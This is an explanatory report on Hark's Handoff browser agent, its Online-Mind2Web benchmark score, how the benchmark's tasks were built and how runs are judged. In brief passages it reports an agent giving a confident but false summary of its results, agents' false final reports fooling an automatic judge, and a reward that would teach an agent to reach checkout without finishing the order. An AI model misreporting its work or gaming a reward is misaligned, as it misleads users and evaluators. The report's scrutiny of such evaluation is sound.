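# Hark Handoff's Top Score on the Online-Mind2Web Browser-Agent Benchmark

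## What did Hark announce in August 2026?

On 5 August 2026, the Californian startup Hark previewed Hark Handoff, a browser agent, and reported that it had scored 97.7% on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark in an evaluation dated 4 August. A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by clicking, typing, scrolling or running code in the page. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for judging the results, used to compare systems. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. Agents attempt them on the live sites, which change from day to day, rather than on saved copies, according to *Online Mind2Web*, the benchmark's page at Princeton University.

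Browser agents were already common by August 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer with a browser and a terminal, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google added a feature to Chrome that opens websites and clicks around for the user. Several smaller companies sell similar tools. Hark's announcement was news because of the score and the claims about price and speed.

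### How a browser agent handles one request

A user might ask a browser agent to book a table for two on Friday at 7.30 pm, somewhere Italian near the station. The language model at the centre of the agent takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot open a web page itself. Software called the harness gives the model the page, carries out its actions and controls when the model stops.

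The harness first opens a booking site and captures the page as a screenshot, as text drawn from the DOM (Document Object Model), or both. The DOM is the structured form of a web page that a browser holds in memory and that code can read and change. It is arranged as a tree, and the booking form is a branch containing the date field, the party-size menu and the search button, usually with labels. The model can therefore read the exact wording, and code can reach each button. A screenshot is better for spotting problems such as a cookie notice lying across the search button, because the DOM may list both items without plainly showing that one covers the other.

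The harness then sends the model the page, the user's request and a list of the agent's actions so far. The model returns an action, such as a click on the date field. The harness turns that action into a mouse or keyboard event, and the website responds much as it would to a person.

The harness then captures the changed page, and the model compares it with the expected result of the action. If the calendar has opened on the wrong month, the next action is to click the forward arrow. Or 7.30 may no longer be available, and the site may offer 7.15 and 8.00 instead. The request doesn't include a preference between those times, so the agent has to choose or ask. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

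Some agents take several actions in one step. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave a model only a terminal (a window for typed commands) and let it control the browser by writing short programs. One program can fill in the date, time and party size together, and the user can run it again next week. The drawback is that the model has to predict how the page will behave when it writes the program, while an agent that checks the page after each click can adjust as it goes.

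Whatever the method, each attempt produces a trajectory, an ordered record of the agent's actions and screenshots. Evaluators read trajectories to judge whether the agent did what the user asked, and the success rate is the share of tasks they judge fully completed. There is no partial credit, so an agent that books the right restaurant on the right day but at the wrong time fails the task.

### The company and the announcement

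Brett Adcock founded Hark, which launched publicly in March 2026. He had earlier co-founded the hiring company Vettery, the aircraft maker Archer Aviation and the robotics company Figure AI, and still leads Figure. In May, Hark announced that it had raised over $700 million at a $6 billion valuation. Parkway Venture Capital led the round, and Nvidia, Intel Capital and Qualcomm Ventures joined. Hark had 70 employees at the time and had revealed very little about its product, according to daily.dev's *Hark raises $700M Series A for its secretive “universal” AI interface*. It planned to release AI models and software first, then consumer devices designed around them.

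Handoff was the first part of that plan to appear. In the press release, Hark (2026) called it "the World's Best Web-Browsing AI Agent" and wrote that it had recorded "the top-ever score in web use" on Online-Mind2Web, ahead of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The first claim is much broader than the second. Hark named no other benchmark in the release and did not give the score there. The press got the 97.7% figure from Hark's accompanying research preview, in which the company described its methods and comparisons.

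Those comparisons included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product*. Hark left out the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. "Top-ever" therefore refers to published scores and does not establish that Handoff would have beaten every model that existed at the time.

Outsiders had little other evidence of how well Handoff worked. They could not try it when it was announced, because Hark only opened a waiting list that day and promised a release by the end of the summer. Adcock posted a video in which Handoff assembled a bouquet from flowers the user had named, along with the looser instruction to include "some of the florist's choice". That instruction was a fair test of how an agent handles vague requests, but the video showed only part of the process. Mehta concluded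 in *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks* that it gave no real basis for judging how well the agent worked.

### What Handoff does with a request

Hark gave two reasons for building a browser agent. According to its internal research, 74.9% of all computer use takes place in a browser, and few websites offer a public API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to a site directly. A restaurant-booking service with an API could accept a reservation from another program as a single structured message, but without an API, that program has to use the same pages as a human customer. Hark named Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn as sites that Handoff can use although they offer no official API.

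When a user hands over a task, Handoff starts a virtual computer, which runs as software on a remote server and has its own browser, file system and terminal. The agent operates this computer with a cursor and keyboard. Hark does not need to write a separate integration for each site, and the company says Handoff can interpret websites it has not encountered before. Like the agent in the restaurant example, it uses both the page's structure and its appearance.

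Because the agent works on a virtual computer, the user's own machine stays free and downloaded files land on the remote machine. The virtual computer also lets the agent work in parallel. Abidur Chowdhury, Hark's head of design, described a search for a dentist who takes the user's insurance and has a free appointment before work. Handoff could open several browsers at once, scan the practices and narrow the list.

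Users can connect their existing accounts. Without them, many of Hark's advertised uses would have little value, such as ordering dinner on DoorDash or Uber Eats, booking flights with United, Delta or American, and messaging job candidates on LinkedIn. An agent inside a user's account can spend money and write to people in that user's name, so a wrong click is more serious than it would be in a search for information. Connecting an account also gives a computer under Hark's control access to it. At the preview, Hark deferred most details about security and privacy until the product's release.

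One safeguard is for the agent to stop before the last step. In *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI*, Wong (2026) describes watching Chowdhury order a Filet-O-Fish through DoorDash around the time of the public release in October. Handoff clicked through the website for several minutes and left Chowdhury to confirm the payment. This pause guards against an unwanted purchase if the user reads the order before approving it. It helps less when the harm can come earlier in the task, such as when the agent messages the wrong person.

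### Training, and what "the next action" means

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, which gives it general knowledge of language and much else. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks. Hark has so far done only post-training, adapting an existing model to operate a browser, and it planned to begin pre-training later in 2026. The company told Mehta's readers, in effect, that this order lets it improve its data, training infrastructure and techniques more quickly.

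Hark's post-training has two parts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good behaviour. For the restaurant booking, an example would pair a screenshot of the form with the correct click, and training would adjust the model to make that click more probable. The weakness of this method is that demonstrations mostly show things going well, so an agent that opens the wrong menu may reach a page that no demonstrator visited.

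Reinforcement learning deals with this more directly. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. According to the primer *agentic RL*, the model has to discover the correct answer at each step by trying things and observing what follows, rather than being given it. The model therefore learns from its mistakes and recoveries too. Much depends on the reward. If it counts an order as complete when the agent has only reached the checkout page, the model will learn to reach that page rather than to complete orders.

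Other developers had also turned general models into agents. *Training for Computer Use* reports that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University built UI-TARS by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL, an existing model that handles images and text, to choose mouse clicks and key presses. Starting from someone else's model is common, but it makes it hard to tell how much of Handoff's ability Hark added.

Hark says its model predicts the next action, while a language model predicts only the next token. This description has at least two possible technical meanings.

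The simpler possibility is that the model still produces tokens, and the tokens spell out an action. A click might come out as the short text "click 412 230", with the numbers giving a position on the screen. If *s* stands for the page, the request and the history, and the action *a* consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, then the probability of the action is a product of ordinary next-token probabilities:

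*P*(*a* | *s*) = *P*(*t*₁ | *s*) × *P*(*t*₂ | *s*, *t*₁) × … × *P*(*t*ₖ | *s*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁)

On this reading, the model predicts the next action by predicting several tokens in a row. It differs from a chatbot in its training data and reward.

Alternatively, Hark could have changed the architecture itself, so that the model's output stage produces the type of action and its position on the screen in a single pass. This could also save time, since the model would no longer have to write out each action piece by piece.

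The press release does not address this. The first reading fits better with what Hark has said about adapting an existing model, though a developer can also attach a new output stage to an existing model. Hark has also not named the base model or described its training data, as VentureBeat pointed out. Without that description, an outsider cannot check whether the training included the benchmark's websites or tasks much like the 300 in the test.

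### The claims about price and speed

Hark wrote that it can serve Handoff at "less than 1/10th the token price" of its rivals. AI companies charge developers by the token, and charge more for what the model writes than for what it reads. Hark did not specify in the release which rival it meant. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, gave the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice that of GPT-5.4. To match Hark's claim, Handoff's prices per million tokens would have to be below $0.50 for input and $3 for output if the rival is GPT-5.5, or below $0.25 and $1.50 if it is GPT-5.4.

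The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the agent uses. In a hypothetical but plausible case, an agent takes 20 steps, and at each step reads 10,000 tokens of page content and history and writes 200. The task costs $1.12 at GPT-5.5's rates and about 11 cents at a tenth of those rates. If the cheaper agent needs 40 such steps, its cost rises to about 22 cents, which is a fifth of the GPT-5.5 cost instead of a tenth. Running the virtual computer adds to the cost. To compare the agents properly, a buyer would need the cost per completed task.

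Hark reported that Handoff responds faster than its competitors. It timed the competing models in its own test environment, and VentureBeat found no independent check of those timings. Response times depend on the harness, how much reasoning the tester allows each model before it acts, and how busy the provider's servers are, so a competing model might be faster or slower in its developer's own product.

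Being faster than other agents is a modest standard for simple errands. Watching the DoorDash order, Wong remarked that he could have placed it faster himself with the app. Chowdhury answered that the user can do something else in the meantime. That is reasonable as long as the agent can get the order right without supervision.

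## What do the benchmark's 300 tasks ask an agent to do?

Each Online-Mind2Web task is a short errand on a named website, such as finding the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways or finding an adult husky near zip code 10019 on a pet-adoption site. The agent gets the site's address and usually one sentence of instructions. The dataset also gives the number of steps a person needed, according to *Online Mind2Web*, but it has no answer key. The right answer on a live site may be different next week, and many tasks only require the agent to end up on a particular page.

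### Why the researchers built a new test

A team from Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, released the benchmark in April 2025. In a blog post about it, Xue, Qi and colleagues recalled hearing "2025 will be the year of agents" throughout NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2024. Published scores seemed to support this optimism. OpenAI and Browser Use, a company that makes an open-source browser agent, had both reported nearly 90% on WebVoyager, the most widely used test on live websites.

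Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) suspected that existing tests were too easy, and *An Illusion of Progress?* describes weaknesses in each type. Mind2Web, an earlier dataset from the Ohio State group, used saved copies of web pages. These hold only part of a site, so an agent cannot explore it and has to follow the route a person took when recording the task. WebArena and similar tests used working replicas of websites, which agents can explore, but copying a modern site in full is so laborious that these tests cover very few sites. AssistantBench used live sites but included only questions with a fixed answer. That makes marking easier, but it excludes anything that changes over time, such as ticket prices, and any task that ends in an action.

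WebVoyager allowed a wider range of tasks on live websites but covered only 15 sites. A language model wrote new tasks modelled on Mind2Web's, and many of these needed very little use of the website. Some tasks also became outdated. Before running the test, Browser Use added a year to flight and booking dates that had passed and removed 55 tasks, saying that some tasks were impossible.

To find out how much skill WebVoyager required, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only wrote a Google Search query, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there. They ran it on 100 WebVoyager tasks sampled across the 15 sites, judged the outcomes by hand and found that it had solved 51.

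The same agent solved 22 of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and one of the 33 hard ones (3%). Samples of this size could differ by about a dozen points by chance, but a 29-point difference would be very unlikely.

The experiment is good evidence that most of the new tasks require an agent to use the website. It is weaker evidence that the tasks are difficult for an agent that can already do that, and many of the easy ones mainly require finding the right page. Still, four of the six browser agents that the team tested in 2025 completed only about 30% of the tasks.

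### How the researchers chose the tasks

The team started from the original Mind2Web, released in 2023, which has 2,350 tasks according to OSU NLP, Ohio State's language-processing group. They drew 650 tasks at random and checked whether each one still worked. About two years after the release, 47% of the sample, or about 305 tasks, were no longer valid or had an outdated recorded solution.

The researchers filtered out three kinds of task:

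- requests so vague that they could mean several things
- requests that a website could no longer fulfil, for example because it had removed a feature
- tasks on sites with strong protection against bots, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs.

The 300 tasks come from four sources. Of these, 167 are Mind2Web tasks chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and another 24 are Mind2Web tasks rewritten to make them solvable or clearer. Another 34 come from Mind2Web-Live, an adaptation of Mind2Web for live sites, and the other 75 are new tasks written for websites with a lot of traffic.

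Three-quarters of the benchmark therefore comes from Mind2Web in some form. One advantage of Mind2Web's tasks is that people wrote them. Xue and colleagues argue that tasks written by a language model tend to be biased and alike, and describe their own as coming from real-world users. That description is a little generous, because the original tasks were crowdsourced and their writers may not have needed the errands done. The drawback of reusing Mind2Web is its age. OSU NLP had posted 1,009 of its tasks openly as training data, while restricting access to the rest to prevent leaks. Developers could have trained their models on some of these tasks, or on very similar ones, before Online-Mind2Web existed.

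The 75 new tasks are more varied. One is to make a meme on Imgur with a frog in the background and the words "Enjoy your life". Others are to solve the first trending puzzle on Chess.com, find the right Nvidia driver for a particular server, and estimate the federal income tax on $158,500.

### What makes a task easy, medium or hard

Each task's difficulty tier depends on how many steps a human annotator took to complete it. There are 83 easy tasks (up to 5 steps), 143 medium ones (6 to 10) and 74 hard ones (11 or more). *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, a paper on training agents, still gave these counts in January 2026. An agent doesn't fail a task just by taking more steps than the annotator did.

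One of the easy tasks is to open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin on Allrecipes. Any sirloin recipe will do, so the agent can search for the ingredient, open a result and go to the reviews. A medium task is to use California's state website to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. The agent has to set the type of work, the hours, the county and the minimum pay, and all four have to be right.

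In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller gives a Booking.com holiday package as an example of a hard-tier task. The agent must find the cheapest combination of hotel, flight and car from New York to San Francisco for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa. Müller is a co-founder of Browser Use, which has run its own agent on all 300 tasks.

To complete this task, the agent first has to find the part of the site that sells flights, hotels and cars together as a package. It then enters New York as the starting point and San Francisco as the destination, and sets the number of travellers. It has to list the child as a child, with the right age if the form has a field for it, because the price may be different for three adults. The task as Müller quotes it has no travel dates, so the agent must choose some if the site requires them.

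Once the results appear, the agent has to narrow them to hotels with free breakfast and a spa. It also has to check that the site has applied both filters, because some pages don't apply them until the user presses a button. Finally, it has to sort the results by price rather than scroll through the list and pick something that looks cheap. The team's instructions for WebJudge, the benchmark's automatic judge, require the agent to use the site's sorting function when a task uses words such as "cheapest" or "newest", unless every available item is already on the page.

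That makes seven requirements: the package type, the origin, the destination, the party, the breakfast, the spa and the lowest price. There is no partial credit, so an agent that gets each requirement right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, will complete the whole task only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). To reach 97.7% on tasks like this, it would have to get each requirement right about 99.7% of the time. Real agents can do better than this simple calculation if they recheck their work and correct a wrong filter before finishing.

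The instructions are also strict about numbers. If the user wants something between $25 and $200, a filter of $0 to $200 counts as a failure, even though the results include everything the user asked for. OpenAI's Operator, one of the six agents tested in 2025, failed this way when it set the range to 2001 to 2012 in a search for used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012. A filter that is too narrow also fails, since it could hide the best match. An agent that does everything correctly but gets an empty results page still passes.

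The tiers measure the length of a task more than the thought it requires. Looking for a human resources job in Miami on Target's website is a hard task because it took the annotator 14 steps, while finding a neurosurgeon who is over 50 and has an appointment tomorrow is a medium one because it took 8. The length also depends partly on the website, since the same task can take a few clicks on a well-designed site and many more on one that hides its filters in menus.

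### The rules for running the tasks

The organisers require every attempt to begin on the website named in the task, not on Google Search. OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* explains that an agent starting elsewhere may complete the task on an easier site, which would make scores hard to compare. In their own tests, Xue and colleagues told agents not to use Google Search at all, because they wanted to measure how well agents navigate a site. Some tasks take place on other Google services, including Maps, Shopping and Finance.

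The number of steps an agent may take is less uniform. To control costs, the team stopped the open-source agents after 25 steps and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50. A 25-step limit allows 17 extra steps on an 8-step task, but only 9 on the task of working out which benefits an unemployed pensioner in England can claim, which took a person 16 steps. A higher limit gives an agent more chances to recover from mistakes.

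OSU NLP also asks developers not to train their agents on the tasks. An agent trained on all 300 could learn the route through each site and score well without being any better on unfamiliar sites. The ban on training is difficult to enforce. Anyone who downloads the dataset must first share their contact details, but that doesn't show how they use it. The ban on Google Search is easier to check, because a visit to the search page would normally appear in the agent's trajectory.

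### How the organisers replace outdated tasks

The same decay that spoiled much of Mind2Web affects its successor. Shops drop products and redesign their menus, and one of the 75 new tasks concerns Berkeley courses from the autumn of 2023, so it works only as long as the university keeps that timetable online. The organisers have promised to replace tasks that stop working, and they list the changes on the dataset page. By March 2026, the list was as follows:

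| Date of change | Tasks replaced |
|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | 6 |
| 3 November 2025 | 36 |
| 23 November 2025 | 2 |
| 11 December 2025 | 5 |
| 14 December 2025 | 2 |
| 2 January 2026 | 1 |

In total, the organisers have made 52 changes to 49 tasks, about one in six, with three tasks replaced twice. They try to keep each new task on the same website and at a similar length. Since November 2025, they have added a date to each new task's identifier so that testers can tell the versions apart.

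The organisers said they replaced tasks in the large November update because the tasks were no longer valid or involved sites with CAPTCHAs. In a set of 100 tasks from the older version, the update replaced all four on Macy's, all three on GameStop, both on Reddit, and both on Redfin. This suggests that whole sites had become a problem, probably because they had started blocking agents. A new task on the same site would not solve that, so the organisers may have had to move some of these tasks to other sites.

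Because of the update, a score from before November 2025 and one from 2026 come from somewhat different tests, and the later version may be easier to complete in full. If all 36 tasks had been impossible just before the update, no agent could have scored above 88% on the full set. The real ceiling was probably higher, since some agents can get past a CAPTCHA that stops others.

Replacing tasks has not removed every faulty one. Müller attributes Browser Use's few remaining failures to unavailable or changed sites and ambiguous instructions. The organisers have promised to revise the simple tasks once agents score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. None of the entries up to March 2026 describes such a revision.

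### What the tasks leave out

The researchers deliberately excluded sites with heavy bot protection at the start and later removed tasks on sites that had added CAPTCHAs. This is sensible if the aim is to compare how well agents navigate, because navigation can't be tested if a site blocks the agent at the front page. But users will also want to send agents to protected sites, and the benchmark gives little idea of how often those sites would block an agent. All the tasks are in English, and many depend on American zip codes.

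Vague requests are mostly absent too, although some tasks leave out details. In one, the agent must browse Craigslist for apartments with at least two bedrooms and two bathrooms for up to $4,000 a month, but the task doesn't specify a city. An evaluator can accept any city, so the omission matters little in a test. A real user would have a city in mind, and a good agent might need to ask which one, but the benchmark has no user to answer.

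The tasks rarely involve anything hard to undo. In the same set of 100 from the older version, 93 only require the agent to find, open, filter, compare or calculate something. Four of the other seven end with an item in a shopping cart, such as a pair of headphones on Amazon. The remaining three are to set a GameStop branch as the user's home store, proceed with an in-store laptop trade-in at Best Buy, and contact the seller of the New Mexico plot of land with the lowest price per acre. None of the 100 comes with a password or a payment card.

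The land task is an exception, because a message to a seller cannot be taken back. In another task, a user named Mike wants to send a friend a gift card from the department store Dillard's, which would normally require a payment. Such tasks are rare because the websites are live, so every completed test run would place a real order or send a stranger a false enquiry.

The benchmark therefore covers the early steps of many errands that Hark advertises for Handoff, such as finding a product and putting it in the cart, but it seldom covers the payment or the message at the end.

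## Who decides whether a task was completed?

Two kinds of judge decide whether an agent has completed an Online-Mind2Web task: WebJudge, a language model with a fixed set of instructions, and a team of human reviewers. Both work from a recording of the attempt, without a stored answer to compare it with. WebJudge is quick and free, but the human verdicts count for more on the leaderboard. When an agent fails only a handful of its 300 tasks, a few mistaken verdicts can change its rank.

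### Why the tasks have no answer key

A program can grade a task if the correct result stays the same. Mind2Web-Live, for example, gave each task a set of checkpoints, such as a web address that the agent had to reach. These checkpoints go out of date as live sites change. If a shop moves its sale page to a new address, the program will mark every correct attempt as a failure until someone updates the checkpoint.

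Stored answers can go out of date even faster. One Online-Mind2Web task is to open the week's first trending project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and find the open issue with the most comments. The answer may change within a day.

Rules also miss many successes on more stable sites. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) built AgentRewardBench from 1,302 trajectories across five web benchmarks and asked experts to label each one. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes given by the benchmarks' own rules (precision), but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes (recall).

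### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

In one task, the agent has to show the list of men's blazers in black, size M, on Uniqlo's clothing site. When OpenAI's Operator attempted it in 2025, it first clicked on blue, then noticed the error and switched to black. WebJudge receives the task, the list of actions and a screenshot from each step, and works through them in three stages.

It first lists the task's key points, which here would be men's blazers, black, and size M. Its instructions forbid adding anything the task does not state, so it shouldn't require the blazers to be in stock.

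Next, it describes each screenshot separately and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much it shows about completing the task. It keeps those that score at least 3. A screenshot of a cookie notice might get a 1, while one of the results page with black and M selected should get a 5. The screenshot with blue selected would probably be kept too, since it shows a filter.

Finally, the model reads the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, and gives a verdict of success or failure. The list shows that Operator chose black after blue, so the early mistake should not count against it. If Operator had never applied the filter, the verdict should have been failure. An agent that only types "men's blazer black size M" into the search box should also fail, because a search can return items that don't match.

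WebJudge differs from earlier judges mainly in its second step. The judge that came with WebVoyager read all the screenshots at once, which can overload a model because Operator's recordings often contain more than 100. Autonomous Evaluation used only the last screenshot, so it could miss a filter that the agent had set several pages earlier. Xue and colleagues found that both methods agreed with people less often as Operator's runs grew longer, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

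WebJudge sends the model a separate request for every screenshot, plus one for the key points and one for the verdict, so a run with 100 screenshots needs 102 requests. To reduce the cost, the team trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to choose the screenshots.

### Why the agent's own report does not count

Most agents finish with a message telling the user what they have done. WebJudge is not given this message, because such messages are often wrong. On a task to find Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use's agent returned a confident list with prices and mileages, but one of the cars was in Wisconsin and another was in California.

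A judge that relied on this message could have passed the run. Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's judge, which does read the agent's final answer, often marked failed runs as successful because of such false statements. They suggest this may have contributed to the high scores companies had reported on WebVoyager. Another reason to leave the message out was that some agents, such as SeeAct, don't write one. The OSU NLP Group now tells submitters to list only factual actions, such as clicks and typed text, and to remove anything else the agent wrote.

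Under this rule, an agent can pass a task that asks for information even if it gives the user the wrong answer. If it opens the right Qatar Airways page but misreports the baggage allowance, WebJudge can still pass it because the correct figure is in the screenshot. The people who labelled the runs in 2025 also worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots. A high score on the benchmark is therefore better evidence that an agent reaches the right page than that it reports the page correctly.

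Later work suggests that the agent's claims are also harder to judge than whether it completed the task. *EVIDENT* (2026) tests agents that work through graphical interfaces, and separately assesses whether the agent completed the task and whether the evidence supports its claims. The test's three automatic judges matched human labels 88% to 92% of the time. They rarely disagreed with people about whether the task was complete, and most disagreements were about the evidence.

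### How often WebJudge agrees with people

To test WebJudge, Xue and colleagues ran six agents on the benchmark and labelled every trajectory by hand. At least two people labelled each one, and a third settled any disagreement. The team then compared these labels with WebJudge's verdicts, trying two OpenAI models as the judge: o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

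| Agent | Success rate, human evaluation | Success rate, WebJudge with o4-mini | Success rate, WebJudge with GPT-4o | Agreement rate, o4-mini and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% | 87.0% |
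| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% | 86.3% |

With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on an average of 85.7% of trajectories, and its estimates of the agents' success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points. With GPT-4o, agreement was 83.6% and the average difference was 7.8 points. WebJudge's estimates were too high for all six agents with GPT-4o and too low with o4-mini. The organisers ask submitters to use o4-mini.

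The 3.8-point gap makes WebJudge look more accurate than it is, because opposite mistakes cancel out in the total. People passed 92 of SeeAct's 300 runs and WebJudge passed 90, but they disagreed on about 44 runs. WebJudge must have failed about 23 runs that people passed, and passed about 21 that people failed.

Errors that cancel out do little harm when the agents' scores are far apart. WebJudge ranked Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and SeeAct in the same order as people did, but it changed the order of the other three, whose scores from human judges were within two points of each other.

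The leading agents' scores are now closer together than that. An agreement rate of 85.7% means about 43 disputed verdicts in 300, while Handoff's score of 97.7% means seven failed tasks. The success rates also varied when the team ran the GPT-4o version of the judge three times on the same recordings, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 points, or about three tasks. WebJudge therefore cannot show which of two agents is better if one failed seven tasks and the other eight.

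The figure of 43 is not a forecast for Handoff, because agreement depends heavily on how often an agent succeeds, and the agents in the test succeeded only 28% to 61% of the time. A judge that rejected every run would agree with people 70% of the time on an agent that fails 70% of its tasks. If people passed 97.7% of an agent's runs, a judge that accepted every run would have an agreement rate of 97.7%, well above WebJudge's average.

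The gap can be much larger than 3.8 points for newer agents. Steel's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists an earlier version of Yutori's Navigator at 78.7% by human evaluation and 64.7% by WebJudge, a difference of 42 tasks. For Claude 4.5, WebJudge's score was higher than the human one, at 59.3% compared with 55.0%. Navigator therefore led Claude 4.5 by almost 24 points by human evaluation but by only about 5 by WebJudge.

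### What later tests of automatic judges found

Automatic judges often pass runs that failed. Lù and colleagues tested 12 language-model judges on AgentRewardBench, and none reached a precision of 70%, meaning that experts considered more than 30% of the runs each judge passed to be failures. Xue and colleagues later tested WebJudge on the same benchmark. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, but it recognised only 47.8% of the successful runs. With GPT-4o, its precision was 73.7% and it recognised 71.2% of them.

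WebJudge did worse in a study by Microsoft Research and Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, collected 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with the human labels on 64% of the runs and passed 40% of those that people had failed.

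Several features of this test make WebJudge look worse than it did in 2025. Fara-7B succeeded on only about one run in six, so WebJudge had many failures it could pass by mistake. The researchers also defined failure more broadly, counting false statements by the agent and unrequested extras, such as an additional item in the cart. WebJudge cannot detect false statements in messages it isn't given. The researchers were also promoting their own judge, the Universal Verifier, and the human annotators used a list of criteria that the Universal Verifier had written. Still, 40% is far too high to treat a pass from WebJudge as proof of success.

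Using a newer model in WebJudge helps only partly. When Rosset and colleagues replaced o4-mini with GPT-5.2, wrong passes fell from 40% of failed runs to 26%, but wrong failures rose from 12% of successful runs to 29%. *StructAgent* (2026) used WebJudge's method with another recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, on tasks from the original Mind2Web. Its verdicts matched people's on 129 of 150 runs, with 7 wrong passes and 14 wrong failures. That is 86.0% agreement, almost exactly the 2025 figure.

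Giving a judge better evidence seems to help more than using a better model. The Universal Verifier selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement separately, so it is less likely to miss an important one in a long run. It agreed with people on 88% of the Fara-7B runs and wrongly passed only 8% of the failures. It was also stricter than WebJudge, scoring a GPT-5-based agent at 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with WebJudge's 62.0%.

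A judge can also use the traffic between the browser and the website as evidence. When an agent applies a price filter, the browser usually sends the price limits to the site's server, and a record of that request can confirm that the agent applied the filter even if the screenshot is unclear. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduced a judge called NavEval that uses these requests. On runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, its verdicts matched people's 97.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge. NavEval ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and WebJudge on o4-mini, so the newer model may explain part of the difference.

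Even 97.0% agreement would leave nine disputed verdicts in 300, more than Handoff's seven failures. All three agents in that comparison also failed about 70% of their tasks, and failing agents can be easier to judge. *Ego2Web* (2026), a live-web benchmark with tasks based on first-person videos, found high agreement for agents that rarely succeeded, because people and automatic judges both recognised the obvious failures. Stronger agents produced more partial successes, which were harder to judge. WebJudge's average agreement there was 76% to 78%, depending on the model.

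### How reliable people are

Human labels are the standard in all these tests, but people disagree too. AgentRewardBench's annotators gave the same verdict 89.3% of the time. In the Fara-7B test, pairs of annotators agreed on the outcome of only 79.6% of 103 tasks. Some disagreements come from carelessness and others from ambiguous tasks. If someone asks for a table through one booking site and the agent books it through another, reasonable people may differ on whether the task was completed.

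Rosset and colleagues then showed the annotators the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their own verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after reading about a mistake they had missed. Many of these changes were probably corrections, since a wrong price range or a missing filter is easy to check once you know to look for it, but some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

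If reviewers tend to miss failures, human evaluation will overstate success rates, and the effect could be large for a top agent. A reviewer who missed seven failures would raise a true result of 286 out of 300 (95.3%) to 293 (97.7%). Using several reviewers reduces this risk if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently missed one failure in five, a majority would pass only about one failure in ten. Extra reviewers don't help when a failure is so well hidden that all three miss it.

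### How people judge leaderboard entries now

The rules for human evaluation have become stricter since the benchmark began. In June 2025, developers could label their own agent's runs for the human-evaluation table, and OSU NLP promised to spot-check the labels before adding the result. Older human-evaluated scores may therefore have had less outside review than recent ones.

Careerflow, a company that sells data-labelling services to AI developers and job-search tools to the public, has been the official partner for human evaluation since 1 July 2026. In *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, Kohli (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that it had spent nearly six months working with the organisers on how to judge agents fairly and had already evaluated several agents on the leaderboard.

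A submission now needs both a WebJudge result and a human evaluation, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Several trained reviewers judge each trajectory independently. A quality check then resolves disagreements and re-examines uncertain cases. A final review confirms the verdicts and attaches the evidence for each. The developer receives a pass or fail for every task and an analysis of the errors, and Careerflow sends the result to the leaderboard.

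The full set of 300 trajectories costs $3,500, or about $11.67 each. Careerflow donates part of the fee to the Ohio State group. The price is trivial for a company with Hark's funding, but it could lead a university team to publish only a WebJudge score, which would be hard to compare with the human-evaluated scores at the top of the table.

### What the recordings can't show, and whether retries are allowed

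The developer, not the reviewers, runs the agent and submits a folder for each task containing the screenshots and the list of actions. This makes human evaluation much cheaper and avoids a second run, during which a live site might show a different page. It also makes the reviewers depend on the developer for their evidence. They can see whether a recorded run reached the right result, but the recording may not show how many earlier runs the developer discarded or whether a person helped.

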